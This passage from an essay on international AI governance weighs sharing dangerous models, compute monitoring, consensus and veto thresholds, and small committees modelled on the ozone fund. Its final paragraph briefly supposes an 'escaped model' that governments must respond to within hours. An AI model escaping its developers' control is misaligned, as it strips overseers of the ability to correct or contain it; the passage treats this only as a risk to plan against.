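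This is a strong argument against giving everyone a copy of the most dangerous models, but a weak one against sharing money, internet connections or a tool that only diagnoses crop disease. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and specialised tools. Some sharing reduces the danger, such as giving vetted hospitals defensive tools before attackers get them.

Compute falls in between. A cloud company could provide it without handing over any chips, and could check whether a recipient is training a potentially dangerous model. But the recipient would then have to accept a foreign company monitoring its work, which weakens the independence that shared compute is supposed to provide. A regional body could do the checking instead, if it had the staff.

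Wide participation can also make decisions too slow, because AI can change faster than governments can agree. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. If each country had an independent 2% chance of blocking a decision, ten countries would reach consensus 82% of the time, and all 193 UN members would reach it 2% of the time.

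In this example, the veto causes as much trouble as the number of members. If a two-thirds majority were enough, 193 countries would almost always reach a decision. But a majority can't force the United States or China to comply, so a rule for frontier developers would still need both countries' consent. The ozone fund's committee offers a partial solution, because it is small enough to work quickly and gives rich and poor countries equal votes.

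A few governments with technical staff may have to respond to an escaped model within hours, but all countries could decide beforehand which harms count and who receives compensation, and review the response afterwards. They could also agree on who must warn whom, since a small country can use a warning to protect its hospitals even if it has no vote on the response.
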